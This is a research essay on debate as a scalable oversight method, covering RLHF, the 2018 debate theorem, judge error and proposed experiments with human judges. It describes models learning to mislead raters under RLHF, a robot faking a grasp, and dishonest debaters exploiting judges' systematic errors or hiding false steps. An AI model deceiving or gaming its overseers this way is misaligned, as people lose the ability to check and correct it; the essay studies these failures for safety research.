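# The argument that scalable oversight research needs experimental social scientists

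## Background: training AI on human judgement, and the debate proposal of 2018

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisor cannot check unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, originally meant to be a person, picks the winner. Debate can only work if people judge arguments well enough. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at the AI company OpenAI, argues that social scientists are needed to find out whether they do. The argument relies on two slightly older ideas, training AI systems on human preferences and debate itself.

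### Learning from human preferences

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to specify. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers spent two hours writing a formula to score a simulated robot's movements so that it would learn to do a backflip. The robot learned to flip, but inelegantly. The researchers got a better backflip by having a program infer the formula from a person's choices, which took less than an hour of that person's time.

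*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in detail. The robot starts by moving at random. Every so often, the program shows a person two one- to two-second clips of the robot's behaviour, and the person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that fits these choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which works by trial and error, changes the robot's behaviour to raise its score. The program then takes clips from the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

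The link between scores and choices is a formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores that the reward model gives to clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the reward model gives two clips equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Teaching a simulated robot to backflip took about 900 comparisons. Across their experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, because the reward model scored the rest. The same method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a common way to turn language models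 into assistants, with raters comparing written answers instead of clips.

However, the system optimises the reward model's score, and behaviour that scores well can differ from what people wanted. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. Continued feedback helps with such failures because a person who sees the volleys can rate them lower.

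Human feedback helps much less when the person giving it is wrong. OpenAI reported that a robot trained to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which they could do only because they had noticed that the grasp wasn't real. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for occasional slips, but if most raters err in the same direction, the reward model would learn their mistake as if it were a preference.

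A rater may lack the knowledge to find the faults in a legal analysis or a long program. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some direct evidence of this by comparing human evaluation of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the study attributes much of the problem to wrong outputs that had become more convincing.

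The phrase "scalable oversight" has been used for two problems, a shortage of human time and a shortage of human competence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deals with time. A user who spent a few hours inspecting a cleaning robot's work could say how good it was, but nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on signals that are easy to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifts the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, a problem that more time alone would not solve. The shortage of time remains, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends cheaper AI judges for the bulk of the work, on the grounds that even a reliable method of human oversight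 would cost too much to apply to every action.

### The rules of the debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) approached the competence problem by asking what help a rater would need. If an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, one could train a system to point it out. But that criticism may itself be mistaken, so it must be open to rebuttal, and so must each rebuttal. The result is a debate between two systems that continues until the person knows enough to decide. Irving later told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that the idea began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

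In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

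Irving and colleagues suggested this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves, as programs had recently learned Go. The reward comes from the human judge's verdict, as it came from people's choices between two clips in the backflip experiment. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short during training, so they proposed that a model trained to predict human verdicts should judge most of the debates.

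None of these five rules mentions honesty. A debater is rewarded for winning, even if it wins by convincing the judge of a lie. Irving and colleagues therefore based the proposal on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported the idea with a theorem about an idealised judge, but said that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

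### The holiday example

Their example is a person who asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then says that Bali is out because the person's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

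The judge here has changed sides twice, feeling reasonably sure each time. So the debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

The debate left out many possible arguments. Bali may be too hot, the flight is longer and costs more, and the traveller would have jet lag and might have to take a business call at an odd hour. Each of these points has replies, which have replies of their own. The possible arguments form a tree, with a branch for every statement that a debater could make at every turn. If Bali is the better answer, the real reason lies in the whole tree, which is too large to show to anyone.

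A single path can represent the whole tree of possible arguments because each debater chooses arguments to win. Alice raises the objection to Bali that she expects Bob to have the most trouble answering. Irving and Askell wrote out what happens if she picks heat instead. Bob says that the user prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob says that it is January. She loses that debate too, arguably by more. A good debater would foresee this and raise the passport objection. If the judge sees that objection fail and believes that Alice is good at choosing objections, the judge has evidence that the others would have failed too, without having heard them. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice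 can count the score at the end.

This only works under rules that would seem harsh in ordinary conversation. Alice may not answer the point about Bali by switching to Hawaii, since Bali was already enough to refute Alaska. Bob only has to show that one of Alice's arguments is bad, and he may ignore the rest. Human competitive debaters lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered, but requiring an answer to every argument here would mean having to go through the whole tree again.

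The inference from path to tree also depends on the debaters and the judge. Irving and Askell conceded that answers get worse if debaters are bad at predicting which lines of argument will win. They hoped that misleading the judge would remain a losing strategy so long as the two sides were reasonably well matched. The judge must also recognise that "two weeks" resolves the passport problem. Such judgements are easy for a holiday but much less obviously easy for medicine or a contested moral question, and better debaters do not by themselves make them easy.

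### How experiments measure whether debate helps

Debate is hard to test because systems that broadly exceed human abilities do not yet exist, a problem that Bowman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 for scalable oversight in general. Some systems now exceed most people at particular tasks, but an experimenter still has to arrange a gap between debater and judge and know how large it is. Experimenters usually create this gap through information asymmetry, by letting the debaters see a text or fact that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

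"AI safety via debate" first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with no people involved. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the six pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs, one honest and one lying, each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. This result is encouraging about the structure of the game but provides little evidence about human judges. The debaters also could not lie about the pixels, only choose which ones to reveal.

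Later experiments mostly used reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge had to work out the answer from the quotations and arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that a hidden text is an artificial handicap. A future system may differ from its supervisor in mathematical or logical reasoning, in which case the judge could see every fact and still not follow the argument. They therefore added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, which was simply a weaker language model than the debaters.

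The standard outcome is judge accuracy, the share of questions with a known answer that the judge gets right. Researchers can therefore only test debate on questions somebody has already settled, and hope the results carry over to questions nobody can settle. Most experiments offer two possible answers, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time, and an accuracy of 70% means little until it is compared with how the same judges would have done without debate.

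Researchers can choose what to compare debate with. The most common comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. The adviser has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so the judge cannot do well just by trusting the adviser. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, where one person faces one unreliable expert. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, noted that it is also structured like ordinary use, in which someone reads a single model's answer and wonders whether to believe it.

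But an ordinary model may well be right more than half the time, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that the coin toss makes consultancy a weak baseline. An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time might leave the judge worse off than no adviser. Debate could then beat consultancy without improving on what the judge could do alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had the judge answer without help, which is the more demanding test whenever the judge has some chance of knowing the answer.

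Experimental social scientists routinely make choices like these. They test a claim about people by randomly assigning participants to a treatment group or to a control group that doesn't receive the treatment. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the most likely explanation. Before collecting data, they work out how large a sample they need to detect the expected effect. They also preregister the study, which means filing the hypotheses and planned analysis so that nobody can choose them afterwards to suit the results.

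Studies of debate have met these standards unevenly. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June. They acknowledged that their conditions were not perfectly controlled. Judges may have had practice by the time they judged consultancies that they lacked in the earliest debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 participants across five experiments and had each judge only one debate, so that nothing learned in one could affect the verdict on another.

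## Why debate's safety guarantee depends on facts about human judges

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem about a judge that has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. The theorem is a reason to trust AI systems trained through debate only if people are good enough judges, and mathematics alone cannot show that they are.

### What the theorem proves

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The theorem involves three classes of yes-or-no problems:

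- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.
- NP contains the problems for which such an algorithm can check a proof that the answer is yes. Finding out whether a very large sudoku has a solution may take ages, but checking a completed grid is quick.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

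Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which takes a question q and any statements about it and returns yes or no. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

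| Who speaks before the judge decides | When the answer is yes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| One adviser | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a class that contains NP |
| Alice and Bob in turn, for polynomially many steps | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

An adviser can give the judge a proof to check. In a debate, Alice needs an opening statement that survives every reply Bob could make, and longer debates add further layers of reply. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because its main step, that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a game of this kind, was already a textbook result.

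Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. She must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are down to one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and tested one number instead of a million. If Alice's total was right, she can give true counts at every step and Bob cannot win.

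Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts, and the 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, weakened this requirement. In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem directly, yet beats a dishonest debater with unlimited power. The judge also answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the task is, so a rater might read just a few sentences of a long contract. However, the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full with enough time.

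### From the theorem to a safety argument

Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies, since they did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The argument that debate would make AI systems honest has three premises:

1. Training brings both debaters close to optimal play, where neither could win more often by arguing differently.
2. At optimal play, the honest side wins if the judge decides the last small step correctly.
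3. People decide such steps correctly.

Whether training gets close to optimal play is mostly a question for machine learning. Self-play had produced very strong Go programs, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why it should settle on optimal play. They described one way it might fail, in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because neither tells any, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge in advance and have to learn from its verdicts. It constructs a problem on which competing debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters give at most one wrong answer.

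The theorem establishes the second premise for ideal debaters, but the premise is less secure for real ones. A dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, adds that a debater could use one term in two senses at different points in an argument. A judge who sees only the final step could rule on it correctly and still miss the change in meaning.

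No theorem shows that people decide the last step of a debate correctly. In the 2018 result, the mathematician can choose a judge to suit the problem, but an AI developer has to choose from real people. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their model treated judges as "limited but free of error".

They also gave an example of how strange the last step of a debate could be. Two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says a certain lemma is the first mistake, and they argue until a single inference is left. The judge may then have to decide whether a "free functor" is unique, given that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these terms could still see that the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues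 expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether people are good at checking statements whose words they don't understand. If they aren't, a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

Later theory has mostly taken human judgement as given. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, pointed out that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box that receives a question and returns a verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed verdicts to vary at random, but in slides presenting the work they left to future research the possibility that debaters exploit questions that judges systematically get wrong.

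*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes a person questioning a single model and allows for the person carrying out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in the check. These limits have to be supplied for each application, and somebody would have to measure how people perform to know them.

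A few mistakes by the judge can also cause many mistakes by the system during training. In ordinary online learning, where a system makes predictions one at a time and sees the right answer after each, a good algorithm can bring its error rate down towards the share of those answers that are corrupted. Lechner and colleagues proved that this isn't always possible in debate, where the system sees only the judge's verdicts. Suppose that, with a perfect judge, the best learner makes up to d mistakes before learning the task. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are problems on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. These problems are specially constructed and their debaters cooperate, so the result doesn't predict how training would go in practice. But it means that a low rate of judge error doesn't guarantee a low rate of error in the trained system.

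### Why average accuracy is not enough

Testing judges on a large random sample of small claims would not be enough to support the premise about people. Even if judges got 95% of the claims right, a dishonest debater could choose the kinds of claims they get wrong.

Suppose Alice is honest and her answer depends on 50 small claims, all true. Bob may contest any one of them, and the judge will rule only on that one. The judge has a 95% chance of being right about each claim, independently of the others. If Bob chose a claim at random, he would win 5% of the time. But the probability that the judge would be right about all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the judge would reject at least one true claim, and Bob wins if he can find one.

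A dishonest Alice has a similar advantage because she writes the argument. She can put the false step where she expects the judge to accept it, so Bob may lose even if he identifies the lie.

The 92% is the chance that a usable error exists, so it is an upper limit on how often Bob wins. He cannot foresee a judge's momentary lapse of attention, but he can learn to predict errors that judges keep making in the same direction, and training would reward him for doing so. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few subjects, many debates will contain no claim that Bob can exploit, but debates on those subjects may contain several.

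The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which two programs reveal pixels to an image classifier, is a small example of debaters finding a judge's weak points. Both programs could consult the judge while planning, and they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. For every image, Irving and colleagues had the dishonest program try all nine wrong digits, and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of them succeeded. The honest program's 88.9% success rate with six pixels was therefore measured against the most effective wrong answer for each image. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 85.2% of the time when the debaters chose them.

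When the pixels were random, the judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern. In debate, the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the players could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. An honest player therefore could not refute a false 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

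The result also depended on whether the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar did not have to, and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both rates were still higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels, but with four pixels most of the gain was lost.

A different kind of rule could limit how much depends on a single claim. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors. In their example, Alice defends a claim by saying that two thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it, where a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in her favour. Bob can check one of the papers she counted at random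 and have at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 supported her, one false entry could have decided the matter, and Bob would have had to check all 50.

This makes it harder to hide one decisive falsehood, but the proof still assumes the judge's final ruling is correct. If each disputed paper requires an argument of the same kind, and so on for three levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is only (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, per debate, so the protocol runs many debates. But a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of true final claims would rule against an honest Alice in about 1 debate in 20, more often than a single debate is guaranteed to catch a dishonest one.

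### The threshold model

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed a simple model in which debate acts as an amplifier and works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. A judge above the threshold may be biased but willing to change their mind once someone points out the bias, or able to check facts but unsure where to look. An honest debater can help such a judge reach answers they could not have reached alone. A judge below the threshold may readily accept anything that agrees with their prejudices and ignore evidence against it. A debater's best strategy is then to appeal to those prejudices, and debate leaves the judge with worse answers than before.

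If the model is right, better debaters help only when the judge is above the threshold. Below it, more training makes the debaters better at finding the judge's weaknesses, so bringing them close to optimal play would make the system more dangerous.

Irving and Askell said that the model was only an intuition and gave two ways in which it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very large. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would be inadequate for many of them. The arithmetic of the 50 claims gives some support to both doubts. This is the probability that at least one claim is open to exploitation, if errors are again independent:

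| Judge's accuracy on small claims | Argument with 50 claims | Argument with 500 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 39% |

Neither column shows a sharp threshold. The accuracy a judge needs also rises with the length of the argument, so someone good enough for a short dispute about a holiday may not be good enough for a long one about a medical treatment. Even if there is a threshold, Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above it.

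### The single-pixel image game

The early evidence about human judges came from a game that people at OpenAI played informally. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One player argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They may say anything and draw rectangles to show the judge which part of the picture they mean. Each may also reveal one pixel, which is the only thing they cannot lie about.

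One pixel is enough because a player who leaves a pixel hidden in effect accepts the opponent's claim about it. If Alice says that a certain point is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal the pixel and win. Irving and colleagues gave an example in which Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says that the animal is a dog playing in grass and that this is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel for which Bob has no explanation, and Alice reveals it.

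Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult and that the honest player usually won. They gave no counts and left formal experiments to future work.

The honest player may have won for reasons mostly unrelated to debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell noted that the judge could ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. An honest player can describe the picture, while a human liar has to invent a consistent one quickly. An AI system might do this easily. The OpenAI players knew about the problem, and Irving and colleagues wrote that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

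The liars may also not have been good at the game, and a few rounds among colleagues cannot rule out that people might learn to lie successfully with more practice. For this reason, Irving and Askell stressed that experiments have to test whether the winning strategy is honest.

The game also avoids much of the difficulty with human judges. The judge must follow some reasoning about eyes and grass, but the dispute ends with the colour of a pixel, which almost anybody can see. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether people can judge the last step when it is about an unfamiliar proof or a moral question on which they already have strong views. Irving and colleagues themselves said that it is easy to believe debate works for cats and dogs while doubting that it works for complex moral questions.

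## The 2019 case for experiments with people

Two people can play the single-pixel game with a third as judge, without any machine learning. Language models in 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes studying debate in general the same way, with people as the debaters, rather than waiting for better models. AI safety experiments often took place in video games, robotics or simple grid worlds, but Irving and Askell thought that the weaknesses of human judges might appear only in more realistic settings, such as a discussion of a moral question.

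### People in place of AI debaters

These experiments with human stand-ins are a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which researchers test a computer program that does not exist yet by having a hidden person play its part, except that here nobody hides the substitution. One person argues for the right answer, another argues for a wrong one, and both try to win. The experiment is meant to answer the question, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

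The word "winning" makes the question much harder, because beginners may not yet have found the lies that work on this judge. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against one another and keeping those who win most often, but a better lie might still exist. This step also adds work, because researchers have to make the debaters good before they can measure the judge, and a new task may require retraining them or finding new ones.

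Experimenters also need questions with known answers, which are hardest to find when the subject is values. Ideally, an AI system would give the answer a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and every bias pointed out to them. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, and nobody can observe the answer a person would give in it. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with simpler questions whose answers experimenters can check, then working up to harder ones.

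### Nine requirements for a good task

Irving and Askell listed nine properties they wanted a task to have. The table compares the two kinds of task they had tried.

| Requirement | Reason | Single-pixel image game | Debate between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters know the right answer | They need it to score the judge | Yes | Approximately: the experts agree on it |
| The wrong answer is plausible | An obvious truth would win whoever was judging | Yes | Only if the expert can lie well |
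| Debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise direct questions would do | Yes | Yes |
| A complete proof is longer than the debate | Otherwise one side could write it out and ignore the other | Yes | Depends on the question |
| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw | Yes, single pixels | Yes, for instance short quotations |
| Debaters have no "tells" | An AI liar need not hesitate or look away | No | Partly, if judges read a transcript |
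| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Small samples prove little | Yes | No, suitable experts are scarce |
| The task involves known biases (optional) | Debate might correct them or make them worse | No | Possible with the right subject |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | It should resemble future uses of AI | No | Yes |

In a 2018 talk in London, Askell presented an earlier version of the list and put having enough data among the "less essential" requirements, but it is a demanding one. If judges are right 70% of the time under one set of debate rules and 80% under another, an experiment needs about 290 independent judgements under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each further variation would need a similar number, and Irving and Askell had many variations in mind.

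Several of the requirements conflict. The first two amount to "not too hard" and "not too easy". A judge could often guess the answer to a question when that answer is undisputed, but questions that divide people often have no answer that experimenters could use for scoring. This makes prejudice particularly hard to study, because it is likely to matter most on subjects where people disagree about the truth.

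Requiring debaters to be experts makes it harder to find enough of them, and harder to find ones who can lie well. Physicists, for example, have practice in explaining what they believe, but not in building a consistent false story. Irving and Askell thought that lawyers, politicians and philosophers might be exceptions. They also suggested counting knowledge of subjects such as football or cricket as expertise, which would make debaters easier to find but the task less like science or medicine. Askell also pointed out that future systems will have to argue about how likely something is, but lay judges find such arguments especially hard to assess.

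Experimenters can get a partly known answer by borrowing an existing experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in reply to real job ads, randomly varying whether the name sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. In a debate about such a résumé, experimenters don't need to know whether the applicant deserves the job, because the verdict should be the same whatever the name. If a debater could win by subtly using the name to frighten the judge, debate would have failed. But unlike the original employers, the judges would know they were in an experiment and might behave better than usual.

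Psychologists have also studied choices between gambles, such as whether to take a certain $2 or a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. One line of arithmetic shows that the second option is worth $2.20 on average. An honest debater could write that line down, so the task doesn't meet the requirement that a proof be longer than the debate.

Researchers could use many tasks that each meet some of the requirements. That would cost more, and Irving and Askell worried that it could miss interactions between the requirements. For example, a judge might cope with a subject that is unfamiliar, or with one on which they have strong opinions, but not with a subject that is both.

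### Two debates between experts

Researchers at OpenAI had tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with high probability by making random choices, so the question is roughly whether randomness lets computers solve anything new quickly. The debaters could point to a small part of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To reduce tells, they wrote the transcript with little input from the lay judge in the room, then showed it to several other laypeople.

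In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a debate in which he was the honest debater, but even the judge in the room thought the liar was honest. The judge had subtly misunderstood how Irving framed the question. Because the judge said so little, Irving never noticed, and he spent the debate defending what sounded to the judge like a harder case. A judge who was able to follow arguments could have made the same mistake.

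In the next debate they reported, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Red, the liar, said that a known algorithm needs about N² steps for N inputs. Blue said that the number of steps probably grows exponentially, doubling with every few extra inputs. Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters believed Blue's. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The quote had to be genuine, but they could otherwise lie freely. The transcript was limited to 3,000 words.

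Red described a procedure in which the computer gradually drifts from a starting state towards a solution. Blue was sure that it wouldn't work, but admitted at one point that they would have to do the calculation to know what to dispute. Blue then pressed Red for the precise rule and found a contradiction. In quantum mechanics, the probability of a state is the square of its amplitude, and Blue quoted Wikipedia to show that the probabilities must add up to 1. Red's rule moved an amount from one amplitude to another. Amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, are allowed because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If 0.1 moves from the first to the second, both become 0.7, and the probabilities add up to 0.98. Red replied that a measurement after each step would restore the total. Blue answered that the laws of physics must hold before the measurement too, and then time ran out.

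The judge and everyone who later read the transcript correctly picked Blue. This is more impressive than the result of the cat-and-dog game because the judges had to follow an argument in a field they didn't know. But they all judged the same lie, and the later judges also read the first judge's questions. The question had changed along with the rules, so comparing the two debates can't show that letting the judge speak helped the judges pick correctly. Irving and Askell called the transcript an illustration, not real data, and Askell had told her London audience that they didn't have enough data to be sure that people update in the right direction.

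Letting the judge speak also gives the debaters information they could use to mislead the judge. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that experiments should still tell debaters as much as possible about the judge. If debate were safe only when AI systems knew little about their judges, it might not be safe with very capable systems.

### Seven questions and the search for superjudges

Irving and Askell set out seven questions for social scientists:

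1. How well do people judge debates without selection or training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? They might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time to think.
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people learn to judge better, for instance through practice, peer review or drawing diagrams of arguments?
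5. Which questions do people answer best? Some biases shrink when a question is about how often something happens instead of how probable it is.
6. Which restrictions on debates would help? People may judge calm, factual statements better than emotional ones, or the reverse may be true.
7. Do people judge better in groups?

The hope was to find, train or assemble "superjudges", people unusually good at judging debates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Their skill came partly from methods that others could learn. But unlike forecasters, who eventually find out what happened, debate judges have to decide questions that may never get a confirmed answer. They may also face debaters who have trained to exploit their mistakes, whereas world events aren't chosen to fool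 forecasters.

This makes the third question especially important. Experimenters can identify superjudges only on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. Knowledge often fails to transfer between subjects, but Irving and Askell hoped that the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it doesn't, a judge's excellent record in physics would be little evidence of how well they would judge a debate on medical ethics.

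The seventh question has a mathematical answer if the judges' errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each judge is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge and gets more accurate as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 judges and about 98% with 101. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. In debate, however, all the judges read the same arguments, so a lie that fools one of them may fool the others, and then adding judges helps much less.

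Irving and Askell also did not know how many judges AI training might require. They could not rule out needing up to tens of thousands of people to judge debates or answer questions up to tens of millions of times in total. Teaching the simulated robot to backflip had taken about 900 comparisons, but Askell noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, had played nearly five million games. Judges of the quantum debate were meant to spend at most 15 to 20 minutes on it. At 15 minutes each, ten million judgements would take 2.5 million hours, or 250 hours for each of 10,000 people.

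That would be a large but possible project if ordinary people are good enough, and a much harder one if only superjudges are. If one person in a hundred qualified, recruiters would have to test a million people to find 10,000. The case for seeking unusually good judges therefore also depends on being able to train many more, or on a model that predicts their verdicts accurately enough to replace most of them.

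### Human debaters as proxies for AI

Irving and Askell were mainly worried that experiments would make debate look safer than it is. A human debater may be bad at lying for lack of practice, or may dislike doing it. The honest side would win for a reason that might not apply to an AI system.

Later experiments partly addressed this. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported that dishonest debaters at OpenAI often avoided giving precise answers and steered attention away from weak parts of their arguments. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about a later study, mentions hiring half of New York University's debate team. So people can lie well enough to make some experiments informative, but even skilled debaters might miss a lie that a more capable system would find.

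In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who had led the OpenAI experiments, said she did not expect success with human debaters to give strong assurance about powerful AI. She hoped to do somewhat better by showing why particular rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy, rather than relying only on people having tried and failed to defeat the rules.

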